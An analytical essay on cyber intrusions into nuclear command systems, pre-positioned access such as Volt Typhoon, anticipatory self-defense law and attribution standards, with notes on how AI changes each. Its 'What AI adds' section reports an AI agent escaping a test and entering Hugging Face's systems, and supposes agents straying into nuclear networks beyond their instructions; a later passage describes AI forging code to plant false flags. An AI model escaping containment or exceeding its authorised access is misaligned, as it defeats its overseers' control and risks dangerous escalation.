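Many satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) found that the United States increasingly relied on shared systems and that cost-cutting after the Cold War had left it with fewer backups. Russia and China probably also rely increasingly on shared systems, but they publish less about them. An enemy that wanted only to cut off conventional troops might attack a shared satellite link and also weaken nuclear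 command.

Acton has mainly studied conventional wars and crises, but the risk can arise in peacetime, when governments spy on each other and sometimes leave dormant code in each other's networks. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explains that even a purely defensive government might break into a rival's nuclear networks to learn whether the rival is preparing to launch. Code inside the command network could report continuously, whereas satellites see a given spot only at intervals.

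A state that finds a rival's code in its nuclear command or warning systems has to work out what the code is for, which may take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the code can only copy files, the rival could use the same security weakness to send in something destructive until the state finds and fixes the weakness. A state that is certain the purpose is spying still has reason to worry, because the stolen data might show where its mobile missiles are. It also knows that at least some of its defenses have failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles under camouflage usually can't tell whether the camouflage worked.

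The political setting can greatly change how officials interpret the same intrusion. Suppose a quick first analysis flags 90% of tools meant to disable a system, but also 30% of tools meant only for spying. If one intrusion in twenty is preparation for an attack, a flagged intrusion has about a 14% chance of being one of them (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, against 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285). In a crisis, officials might assume that half of all intrusions are preparation for an attack. They would then put the chance at 75%, even though the code and the analysis were the same.

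Leaders' responses to such interference would depend on what they feared. Chinese or Russian leaders might think the United States was about to destroy their nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them first, most likely in a limited way to frighten the United States into backing down. American leaders are more confident that their forces would survive. But if they thought Russia was tampering with their early-warning system, they might conclude that Russia was trying to weaken their missile defenses before a nuclear attack. In either case, leaders could first threaten nuclear use or disperse mobile missiles, steps that fall short of force but make it more likely.

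The same fear can arise when nobody has targeted a nuclear system. Code meant for a conventional network can spread to a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and these may connect networks that are otherwise separate. Operators may also blame hackers for a fault in old equipment, particularly if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

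The intruder may also be someone other than the suspected state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke said that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

### What AI adds

No publicly known AI-enabled intrusion has reached a nuclear command or warning system. In documented cases elsewhere, AI tools have let hackers attack more organizations, and AI agents have broken into systems that nobody sent them to. For example, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Claims about AI-enabled attacks on nuclear systems are inferences from these cases and from what specialists know about nuclear networks.

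The inference is strongest for unintended spread. Operators can test conventional malware before releasing it, although Acton notes that such tests reveal little without good intelligence about the target. An AI agent chooses its route during the operation. If its operators told it to map an army's supply computers, it might find a password that also opened a shared communications network, and use it. The country that found the agent would have to decide what the intrusion meant well before anyone settled whether the operators' government was legally responsible.

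If AI made spying ten times as common and preparation for attack no more common, the chance that an alarm meant an attack would fall from 14% to below 2% in the example above, so each alarm ought to worry the owner less. But there would also be nearly nine times as many alarms. More of them would come during a crisis, when officials may not reason from peacetime averages.

AI that finds weaknesses faster helps a system's owner as well as an intruder. It could also shorten the dangerous period when nobody knows what a piece of code does. A military could presumably use a model to reconstruct an intruder's actions, as Hugging Face did. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for NTI, say new commercial technology could increase confidence in warnings but could also create new weaknesses in nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and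 Control*, however, warns that AI in these systems could give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

Automated defense creates another danger. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has described how one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Both sides could then retaliate before any person understood what had happened. This scenario is plausible, but it assumes that governments would let their defensive systems act inside foreign networks without human approval.

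### Reasons for doubt

Nuclear networks are probably among the hardest to break into. Three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the country's missile forces, have argued that Russia's command systems are isolated, highly protected and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks", though they considered the radio links to satellites more exposed. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, has called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyze the whole command system.

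Old equipment also gives some protection. Until 2019, part of the network that carries US nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks, which hackers can't reach over the internet. This protection is shrinking as governments replace old equipment with digital systems. Separate networks aren't completely isolated either, because people and suppliers still bring software and parts into them.

Backups limit what a successful intruder could achieve. Acton considers a "kill switch" for a country's nuclear forces fanciful, and thinks an attacker could at most achieve a "pause button" that delays a launch. The country would probably have other channels for sending orders, and given time it could find ways to send them without electronics. However, a government's beliefs about its vulnerability matter as much as the facts, because if it thinks a skilled attacker could disable its weapons without leaving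 a trace, it may suspect an attack even when it has found nothing wrong.

Leaders also have a strong reason not to start a nuclear war over a cyberattack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a wargame with 580 players that tested this. Players who feared that their own command systems were vulnerable had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who thought they had a way into the enemy's systems planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Vulnerability had a slower effect, encouraging players to automate decisions or let lower-level commanders order a launch.

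A wargame can't reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but these results are evidence against the idea that discovering an intruder would quickly lead to nuclear use. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that a government would launch a conventional strike on the apparent source of the intrusion, or take measures that make a later accident more likely. Acton also worries about such measures. For example, a government might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of its weapons because it fears that hackers could use them to lock it out.

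Backups can create risk. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized networks can tempt an enemy to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled ones make accidental escalation more likely. Spreading command across many shared networks might therefore make a crippling attack harder but an accidental intrusion more likely.

### Keeping out of nuclear systems

Acton proposes that states agree not to conduct cyber operations of any kind, including spying, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors couldn't verify such an agreement by counting, as they do with limits on missiles, because a state can't show that it has no code in a foreign network, and the other side can't search its intelligence agencies. Acton suggests instead that each side would scan its own networks, and a state considering cheating would have to expect discovery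 and a response in kind.

An agreement to stay out of nuclear networks would have some precedent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, and three years later an American counterintelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before. But the risk of discovery does little to deter the most skilled intruders, who are also the most likely to get into a nuclear network. The states would also have to agree on which networks were off limits. A government that listed its shared systems would reveal them to its rival, but if it kept the list secret, it would have little basis for objecting when someone entered one by mistake.

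AI agents add to the difficulty because an agent could break the agreement without any official deciding to. Besides agreeing, states would need to set technical limits on which systems their agents can enter. Each state could set these limits on its own. It could also adopt on its own another of Acton's suggestions, that only a head of state or government may approve an operation against nuclear systems.

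Older agreements have covered part of the problem. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, banned interference with the satellites and other means each side used to check compliance. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes.

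In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and it does not prohibit interference with the systems that inform those decisions. Either government could comply with it while its agents searched the other's warning network.

Proposals published in September 2026 would go further. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Both proposals address the risk of an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would still allow a person to order the attack, which Acton's proposal would prohibit. Neither government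 has publicly endorsed either proposal.

Later that month Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement probably would not cover an AI agent sent to spy, since few governments would call that a major military operation.

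The incident channel could help more in such a case, because one government could quickly tell the other that an agent had entered a system nobody sent it to. This would work only if the other government answered the call and believed the explanation. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

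## Malware planted in advance and the right to strike first

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. Hackers with access to a power grid, for example, may do no harm for years but still be able to cut the power. A state that finds a rival's access in its grid before any blackout can't claim that an armed attack has already happened. To justify force, it has to argue that an attack is imminent.

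### What American agencies found

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese government. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA and other American agencies in February 2024, reports that the group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, which has large US military bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

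The hackers typically got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole an administrator's password and copied the file of every user's scrambled password. After that they did little except study the network and return for new passwords. They probably copied one victim's password files from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

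The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt operational technology. They called its behavior "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage", partly because the hackers took passwords but, according to security companies, no other data. In 2023, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft had similarly concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

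This is good evidence of what the access is for, but weaker evidence that China will use it. OODA Loop's *Why restraint defines the 2026 threat assessment* points out that China, unlike Russia, has not been linked to destructive cyberattacks. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China would probably seek conditions for an eventual peaceful reunification with Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agencies expected Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transportation if the United States intervened in a war over the island. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates the cyber risk.

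China denies such accusations and makes the same one against the United States. In August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes court records that list the Department of Energy and power companies among the targets. China's foreign ministry replied that the American statement lacked evidence. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry also accused the US National Security Agency of pre-positioning tools to disrupt the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time.

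Volt Typhoon was still active in October 2026. By then, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, had notified hundreds of victims of an operation that began in late 2023 (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). The victims included water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services organizations. The researchers warned that they had probably not seen all of the group's activity.

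### Why access alone is not an armed attack

Governments judge whether a cyber operation is an armed attack mainly by its consequences, and access that an intruder has not yet used has almost none beyond the cost of investigating it. International law doesn't generally prohibit spying as such, although a state may regard an intrusion into its networks as a breach of its sovereignty. A state that takes this view could respond with countermeasures but not with force.

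Secretly copying the key to a power station makes sabotage possible, but leaving a bomb there with a running timer comes much closer to an attack. Code set to wreck the station's turbines on a certain date would be more like the bomb. Volt Typhoon's access mostly resembles the key, because CISA found that the group relied on valid passwords and rarely used malware once it was inside.

France comes closest to treating access as force. It holds, according to CCDCOE's collection of national positions, that an operation without physical damage may be a use of force, depending partly on how far it intrudes and on its "actual or intended effects". Intended effects could include a blackout that the intruder has only prepared. France still might not claim a right to respond with force, because it sets a higher bar for an armed attack than for a use of force. The United States sets the same bar for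 both, so if it adopted the French criterion, it could treat some dormant access as grounds for self-defense.

In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin (2026) makes a strategic argument that points in the same direction. Lin, who heads the cyber company Twenty Technologies, told a commission that advises Congress on China that data theft, lasting access and disruption are parts of "a single operational continuum". This fairly describes how the same intrusion can serve several purposes, but it makes a poor legal rule. If access alone were an armed attack, the United States could use force against China today because of Volt Typhoon, and China could use force against the United States because of the alleged intrusion at its time center.

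Dormant access might instead count as an illegal threat, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself. Finland says that threatening a grave enough cyberattack could break this ban if the threat were sufficiently precise and directed at another state. Secret access hardly meets that description, because the intruder is trying not to be noticed. A public warning that China would black out California if the US fleet sailed would probably meet it. But an illegal threat would not by itself give the United States a right to respond with force.

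### From the Caroline to the last opportunity

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Five years later, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote to a British envoy that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This became the traditional test for anticipatory self-defense, the use of force against an imminent armed attack.

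Article 51 of the Charter mentions only an attack that "occurs". Schmitt and Pakkam found that governments whose cyber positions address imminent attacks generally accept a right to act against those as well. The African Union, however, calls the question "controversial" and favors a narrow reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

The *Caroline* test judges imminence by how soon an attack will come. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought this would usually be unworkable for cyberattacks, because a victim can seldom predict when an attack will start and its effects may appear quickly. They preferred a standard that scholars developed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which lets a state act first if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Schmitt and Pakkam expect that the United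 States would apply this standard to cyberattacks, since it already does so elsewhere. They cite a 2011 Justice Department paper on killing an American citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader.

Australia has defended the "last opportunity" standard most openly. In a 2017 speech, its attorney-general, George Brandis, described a cyberattack that could kill many people and "might be launched in a split-second". He asked whether anyone could seriously suggest that the victim had no right to act before the attack was launched.

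France is stricter. In exceptional circumstances, it would act against a cyberattack that was about to begin "in an imminent and certain manner" and whose effects could be serious enough. It rejects preventive strikes, which are aimed at dangers that may arise later, such as a rival's AI project that might one day produce a weapon.

Germany says an attack must be imminent, but it also rules out striking someone who "has not yet initiated an attack". These statements are easiest to reconcile if an attack can start before its effects appear, as when the attacker has sent the command to open a dam's gates but the gates are still closed. Brazil accepts self-defense against an actual or imminent attack and says that preventive self-defense has no basis in the Charter or customary law. It does not define "imminent", so its position excludes the *Tallinn Manual*'s standard less clearly than Germany's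 does.

### Dormant access in a power grid during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose American investigators learn that Chinese hackers have held the passwords to a regional power grid for three years. Chinese ships then surround Taiwan, and the US president considers sending the fleet. The two countries are not at war. The United States knows who the hackers are and believes they could cause a five-day winter blackout.

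A state can claim anticipatory self-defense only against something that would itself be an armed attack, so the severity of the expected blackout matters. A five-day winter blackout would probably qualify under several governments' criteria, but the "recoverable" transportation disruptions that American intelligence agencies expect might not.

The table applies each standard at three moments. The answers are judgments, and every "yes" also depends on force being necessary and proportionate.

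| Standard | Investigators find the access in peacetime | The crisis begins and the hackers renew their passwords | The United States intercepts an order to cut the power at 6 a.m. tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* | No | No | Probably, if nothing milder could stop it |
| Australia | No | Only with strong evidence that China has decided to attack | Yes, if this is the last chance to stop it |
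| France | No | No, because the attack is not certain | Probably |
| Germany | No | No | Probably not until the hackers begin to carry out the order |
| Brazil | No | Probably not | Probably |

The second moment is the hardest, because the hackers' behavior then looks much as it does in an ordinary year. Volt Typhoon has repeatedly stolen new passwords without attacking. China's plan may also be conditional. According to Lin, American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that China could consider aggressive cyber operations if it believed a major conflict with the United States was imminent. These operations would aim to slow decisions, cause social disorder and interfere with the movement of forces.

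If China would attack only after the fleet sailed, it is hard to call China "clearly committed" to attacking before the president has decided to send the fleet. Armed forces routinely prepare plans for wars that never happen. Treating a conditional plan as commitment would also let the United States create its own right to strike first by deciding to send the fleet.

At the third moment, the German position could delay the United States by several hours. The delay may not matter if engineers can use the night to lock the hackers out. If they can't, the United States would have to wait for an attack it knew was coming, the result Brandis objected to.

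### When the attack takes seconds

CISA described the people behind Volt Typhoon typing commands by hand. If ordered to switch off sixty substations at once, a human team might need days to check its passwords and prepare. AI agents could keep the passwords up to date and act at all sixty within seconds. Groups that gain access in advance could presumably adopt tools like Artex. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that American officials also link Artex to recent intrusions at the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

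Suppose the United States needs six hours to intercept an order to hackers, understand it and decide what to do. It would then have 66 hours to act if the hackers took three days to carry out the order, but no time if they took ten seconds.

Tests based on time would then almost never permit anticipatory force. Before China gave the order, the attack would not be imminent, and afterward it would be too late to stop it. This problem affects the *Caroline* test and probably Brazil's position, if Brazil measures imminence in time. France's test would rarely be met either, because the United States could seldom be certain of an attack before it happened. Germany's rule would still be clear, but in practice the United States would have to wait for the blackout before using force.

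Australia's standard is the only one of the five that could still permit anticipatory force fairly often. If a blackout could come at any second, every second might be the last opportunity to prevent it. The last-opportunity half of the test would then always be met, and the right to use force would depend on whether the attacker was "clearly committed". AI can make an attack faster without making the attacker's intentions any easier to discover, so a government that treated speed as a substitute for evidence of intent would be claiming a right to strike preventively. Australia's standard remains different from preventive self-defense only if states read "clearly committed" strictly.

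An attack should not count as imminent just because hackers have gained access. Some of Volt Typhoon's access had already lasted five years by 2024, so access is little evidence that an attack will come this week. The start of a crisis should not be enough either. The Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 ended without a war, and if a crisis alone justified striking first, both sides would gain that right just when diplomats most needed time. But if an attack never counted as imminent, a state could not act even if it had proof of an order to attack.

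The most defensible starting point for the right to strike first is the enemy's decision to attack, provided that the victim has strong evidence of it. AI could move that decision much earlier. For example, China might leave an agent in the American grid with instructions to cut the power as soon as American warships left port. No official would need to make another decision, so this would be more like laying a mine than gaining access for later use. Proof of the instructions would give the United States a better argument that China was committed to attacking, although the attack would still depend on whether the ships sailed.

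A missile strike might do little to prevent the attack in that case, and force that would not prevent the attack is hard to justify as necessary. Destroying the hackers' offices would not stop an AI agent that could act without the hackers, and they might have instructed it to cut the power if it lost contact. Even without AI, other hackers elsewhere could use the same stolen passwords.

### Removing the access instead

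A government that knows where hackers are in its power grid's systems can usually change the passwords, disconnect the controllers or send crews to run the substations by hand. If those steps would prevent a blackout, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The argument for force is stronger when officials know that hackers have access but can't locate them in the systems, though officials may then also have less evidence of what the hackers could do.

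Removing only some of the intrusions can still help. Suppose hackers have separate access to sixty substations and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each intrusion. The defenders have only about a 0.2% chance of finding all sixty, but on average they would miss just six. Crews could restore six substations much faster than sixty, so the worst attack still possible might no longer cross the threshold. This assumes the intrusions are independent. If one undiscovered password opened every substation, removing all the other intrusions would not make the substations any safer.

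Volt Typhoon can be hard to remove. The group uses real passwords, so there may be no malware to delete, and it can return even after a victim changes them. The FBI disrupted one of its networks of hijacked devices in early 2024, but the group then relied more on another method, which Black Lotus Labs calls "Silent Train". With this method, the group connects through short chains of hijacked routers and other equipment, and can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that "there isn't one network to take down".

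In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity to run more. They warn that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They want the United States to conduct more cyber operations against the hackers' equipment and to prepare sanctions and export controls. These steps could pressure China without a missile strike, but a cyber operation on Chinese systems would need its own legal justification.

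Removing the hackers is also riskier during a crisis than before one. If Chinese officials saw their access disappearing at dozens of utilities while their ships surrounded Taiwan, they might conclude that the United States was preparing for war, and some might argue for using the remaining access before they lost it.

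## How sure a state must be about who attacked

The Taiwan example assumed that American investigators knew who had broken into the power grid. Attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack, is seldom that certain, and no treaty specifies how certain a state must be before it uses force in self-defense. If a government blames the wrong country, a missile strike is a worse mistake than sanctions because it can't be reversed.

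### From technical traces to a public accusation

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that American investigators first study the malware, the hackers' techniques and what the hackers did after breaking in. They then look for the servers that controlled the operation. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, because hackers often rent or hijack machines in other countries.

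Officials can also suspect a foreign state too quickly. When Australia's first online census crashed within hours in 2016, officials and the public speculated about a sophisticated foreign operation. Egan and Nie (2026), two researchers at the think tank CNAS, write in their commentary *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* that after months of work, investigators found only an amateur attack on a poorly configured system.

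Investigators then compare the technical traces with other intelligence. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics among the evidence they use. Shared code might show that two intrusions are related, but an intercepted message in which an officer orders the second one is much stronger evidence of who was responsible.

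Investigators then have to connect the hackers to a government. Security companies generally stop short of this, and they usually lack access to classified intelligence. They track groups under codenames such as Volt Typhoon, which start as labels for patterns of activity. Finding out who pays the hackers or chooses their targets takes different evidence.

Finally, political leaders decide whether to announce the result. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Wright (2018), then Britain's attorney general, said that Britain does so when it believes this is in its interests, and sometimes tells only the country concerned. A government that stays silent may therefore still have a suspect. A paper from RUSI, a London defense think tank, proposes that Britain also be able to name hackers publicly without blaming a state. That might speed up announcements, but it would not justify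 using force against a state.

The table gives the dates of six well-known attributions. For SolarWinds, the first date is when the intrusion became public, because the hackers had been inside for months by then.

| Case | Attack, or its discovery | Formal public attribution | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014 | 25 |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | December 19, 2017 | 221 |
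| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018 | 233 |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021 | 123 |
| Viasat | February 24, 2022 | May 10, 2022 | 75 |
| Albania | July 15, 2022 | September 7, 2022 | 54 |

Officials may have reached their conclusions well before these announcements. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, and American agencies said in January 2021 that the SolarWinds hackers were probably Russian. An attack that killed dozens of people would also get more investigators than a breach at a film studio. But a government that wanted to strike in the first week would probably have to act on an early assessment. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that meeting a court's standard of proof is extremely hard in the short time that self-defense remains credible.

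### What the Oil Platforms judgment required

The most useful precedent comes from the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988, a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the United States attacked more platforms four days later. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that Iraq might have fired the missile and laid the mine.

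The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States, as the state claiming self-defense, had to prove that Iran had attacked it. If the evidence against Iran was insufficient, the American claim failed, and the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have been responsible.

Most of the evidence about the missile was weak. The satellite images of the supposed launch sites weren't clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer described the missile's path ten years later but had not seen the launch. Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States about three months before the missile strike, but the Court said this did not show that Iran had carried out any particular later attack.

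The evidence about the mine was better. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The Court noted that both sides in the war were laying mines, and called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

Malware evidence often resembles those serial numbers. A match with a group's earlier malware suggests where the code came from, but not who used it this time, and code is much easier to copy than a mine. A hostile speech before a blackout would presumably carry no more weight than the Iranian president's threat did.

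The Court also repeated a warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports of a fact may all come from one source, in which case they are worth no more than that source. Wright said that attributions become more certain as more states take part. This is true if each state has its own evidence, but a dozen governments that endorse one agency's assessment add little except political support.

Sixteen years passed between the first American strike and the judgment. The Court can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so a government planning a strike may never have to prove anything there. The judgment probably matters more as a standard allies and other governments can use to assess the evidence they are shown.

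### Choosing a standard of proof

Lawyers commonly distinguish four standards of proof. The table compares them with the confidence levels American investigators use, as the Congressional Research Service defines those levels. The match is exact for the top two rows and approximate for the last.

| Standard | What the evidence must show | American confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | High |
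| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely than not | Moderate |
| Preponderance of evidence | The claim is more likely than not | — |
| Prima facie | The evidence points toward the claim | Low |

The International Court of Justice has never said which standard of proof applies to self-defense. In the Oil Platforms case, Judge Buergenthal asked what "insufficient" evidence meant, and two other judges criticized the lack of a clear standard. In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, the legal scholar James Green infers from the wording of the Oil Platforms and Nicaragua judgments that the Court was looking for clear and convincing evidence. In Green's reading, the Court was less consistent in its 2005 judgment on Congo and Uganda, demanding convincing proof of some alleged attacks but seeming to ask only whether others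 were more likely than not.

Green wants the Court to openly adopt the clear and convincing standard. A preponderance of evidence would let a state go to war on a 51% probability, while proof beyond reasonable doubt is unrealistic for a government that may have to defend itself immediately. The United States has used similar language, claiming "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for its bombing of Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. In each case it judged its own evidence. Its claim that the factory it destroyed in Sudan was linked to chemical weapons later came under serious doubt.

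The standard most often proposed for self-defense is also less demanding than it sounds. It corresponds to moderate confidence, which by definition means that someone else could have carried out the attack. A government could honestly say that it had met the standard while its analysts still had that doubt.

Many scholars favor a sliding scale, under which a graver response requires stronger proof. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, call this the prevailing view. A government might then disable a suspect's server on evidence that would not justify bombing the building that houses it. One objection is that the worst attacks, which may call for the strongest response, become the hardest to answer if the attacker hides well.

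Green objects for a different reason. Whether an armed attack has occurred is the same question in every case, so Green thinks it should always require the same proof. The two positions are compatible if states apply one high standard to any use of force and lower standards to milder responses. The victim of a well-hidden attack could then choose a milder response while it looked for better evidence.

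### What governments say about certainty and evidence

Governments have published only general statements about how certain they must be about who attacked. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic for "a sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia wants reasonable but not absolute certainty. Brazil says that the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks is no excuse for lowering the standard. None of these statements is specific enough for an outsider to apply to a particular case.

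Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, disagree about whether the law requires a state to have any minimum level of certainty about who attacked it. The Europeans say that outside a courtroom international law sets no particular standard, and that a state which acts on a mistaken attribution risks breaking the law itself. The Chinese lawyers think a state must meet some threshold before it acts, although they aren't sure that anyone can define it. The Europeans' rule may deter a careful government, but a mistake would come to light only after the accused country had been attacked.

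No state that has published a position accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence, and Wright denied that one exists. Russia has said that states should not publicly blame another state without supplying technical evidence, but it did not call this a legal duty. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that accusations "should be substantiated". *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the governments it examined mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and rarely said how confident they were.

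Governments have good reason to keep their evidence secret. If a government publishes an intercepted order, the other side will change how it sends orders. The evidence may also come from breaking into the suspect's own networks. The Chinese lawyers argue that a state should not base a public accusation on evidence it obtained illegally, while the Europeans would allow this if the attribution is correct. The Chinese rule would exclude some of the strongest evidence a victim could have. But a government that relies on secret evidence when asking allies to support a missile strike can at least show it to them in private.

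### The chance of striking the wrong country

Suppose a cyberattack causes a blackout that kills sixty people. Before examining any forensic evidence, officials estimate a 70% chance that State A was responsible, based on its motives and record. Investigators then find malware in the style of State A's hackers. They would expect to find it in 40% of attacks by State A and 5% of attacks by anyone else, so this evidence is eight times as likely if State A was responsible.

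To combine the two, officials multiply the first number in the odds by eight. This gives odds of 560 to 30, or a probability of about 95%.

Now suppose that other hackers can easily imitate the style, so investigators would find it in about 13% of attacks by anyone else. The evidence is then only three times as likely if State A carried out the attack as if someone else did. The odds that State A did it become 210 to 30, which is a probability of 87.5%.

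If governments ordered twenty strikes on 95% confidence, one would on average hit a country that had not attacked. At 87.5%, one strike in eight would. Yet either result might pass as clear and convincing evidence. The mistaken strikes would kill soldiers or technicians who had nothing to do with the blackout. Their country would have suffered an armed attack and could claim self-defense, and the real attacker might have started a war between two of its rivals.

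To reach 99% from the same starting odds, officials would need evidence about 42 times more likely to appear if State A were responsible than if it were not. A second clue might help, but only if it is independent of the first. If one forger planted both, the second adds almost nothing. Two independent clues, each three times more likely to appear if State A were responsible, would together raise the probability to about 95%.

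As with intrusions into nuclear networks, a crisis can make officials more confident without any better evidence. If State A had threatened the victim the week before, officials might start out 90% sure that State A was responsible, and the easily forged malware would raise that to 96%. An attacker who wanted State A blamed would therefore have reason to wait for a crisis.

But if State A did cause the blackout and is preparing another, a government that waits because it is only 95% sure may lose more people. The case for accepting a one-in-twenty risk of error is therefore much stronger when a strike would stop an attack in progress than when it would only punish one that has ended.

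### False flags and shared tools

A false flag is a trace that an attacker plants to incriminate someone else. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained data copied from a North Korean group's software, but researchers noticed that the data didn't match the rest of the program. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

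Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* assumes that some of the evidence in any case is deliberately misleading. It gives more weight to habits that persist across many operations, such as the choice of victims, than to details a hacker can change quickly. AI could weaken both kinds of evidence. A model given public reports on a group could write code in that group's style and check the forgery for the kind of mismatch that exposed the Olympic malware.

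Human hackers also leave clues to their identity by keeping office hours, misspelling words in ways typical of their first language and reusing old passwords. An AI agent can work at any hour and need not share its operator's habits. If a Russian group and an Iranian one both use the same commercial model, their code may resemble the model's usual output more than either group's own code. This makes forged clues harder to notice, but it should also make investigators trust style less, which would limit what a forger gains.

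The size of an operation used to narrow the list of suspects, because few governments had enough skilled people to attack hundreds of targets at once. In a scenario from CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, the attack seems too well coordinated and widespread for a single adversary. Officials who reasoned from the number of hackers such an attack once required might wrongly suspect an alliance of states, or rule out the small group that did it.

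AI also speeds up the investigation. Companies that monitor networks for clients say it has cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, according to Just Security, though they have an interest in saying so. Chen and colleagues point out that such tools leave the standard of proof unchanged, and that a conclusion nobody can check may count for less. Fast but opaque analysis could help officials choose where to look without giving them evidence to present to the Security Council.

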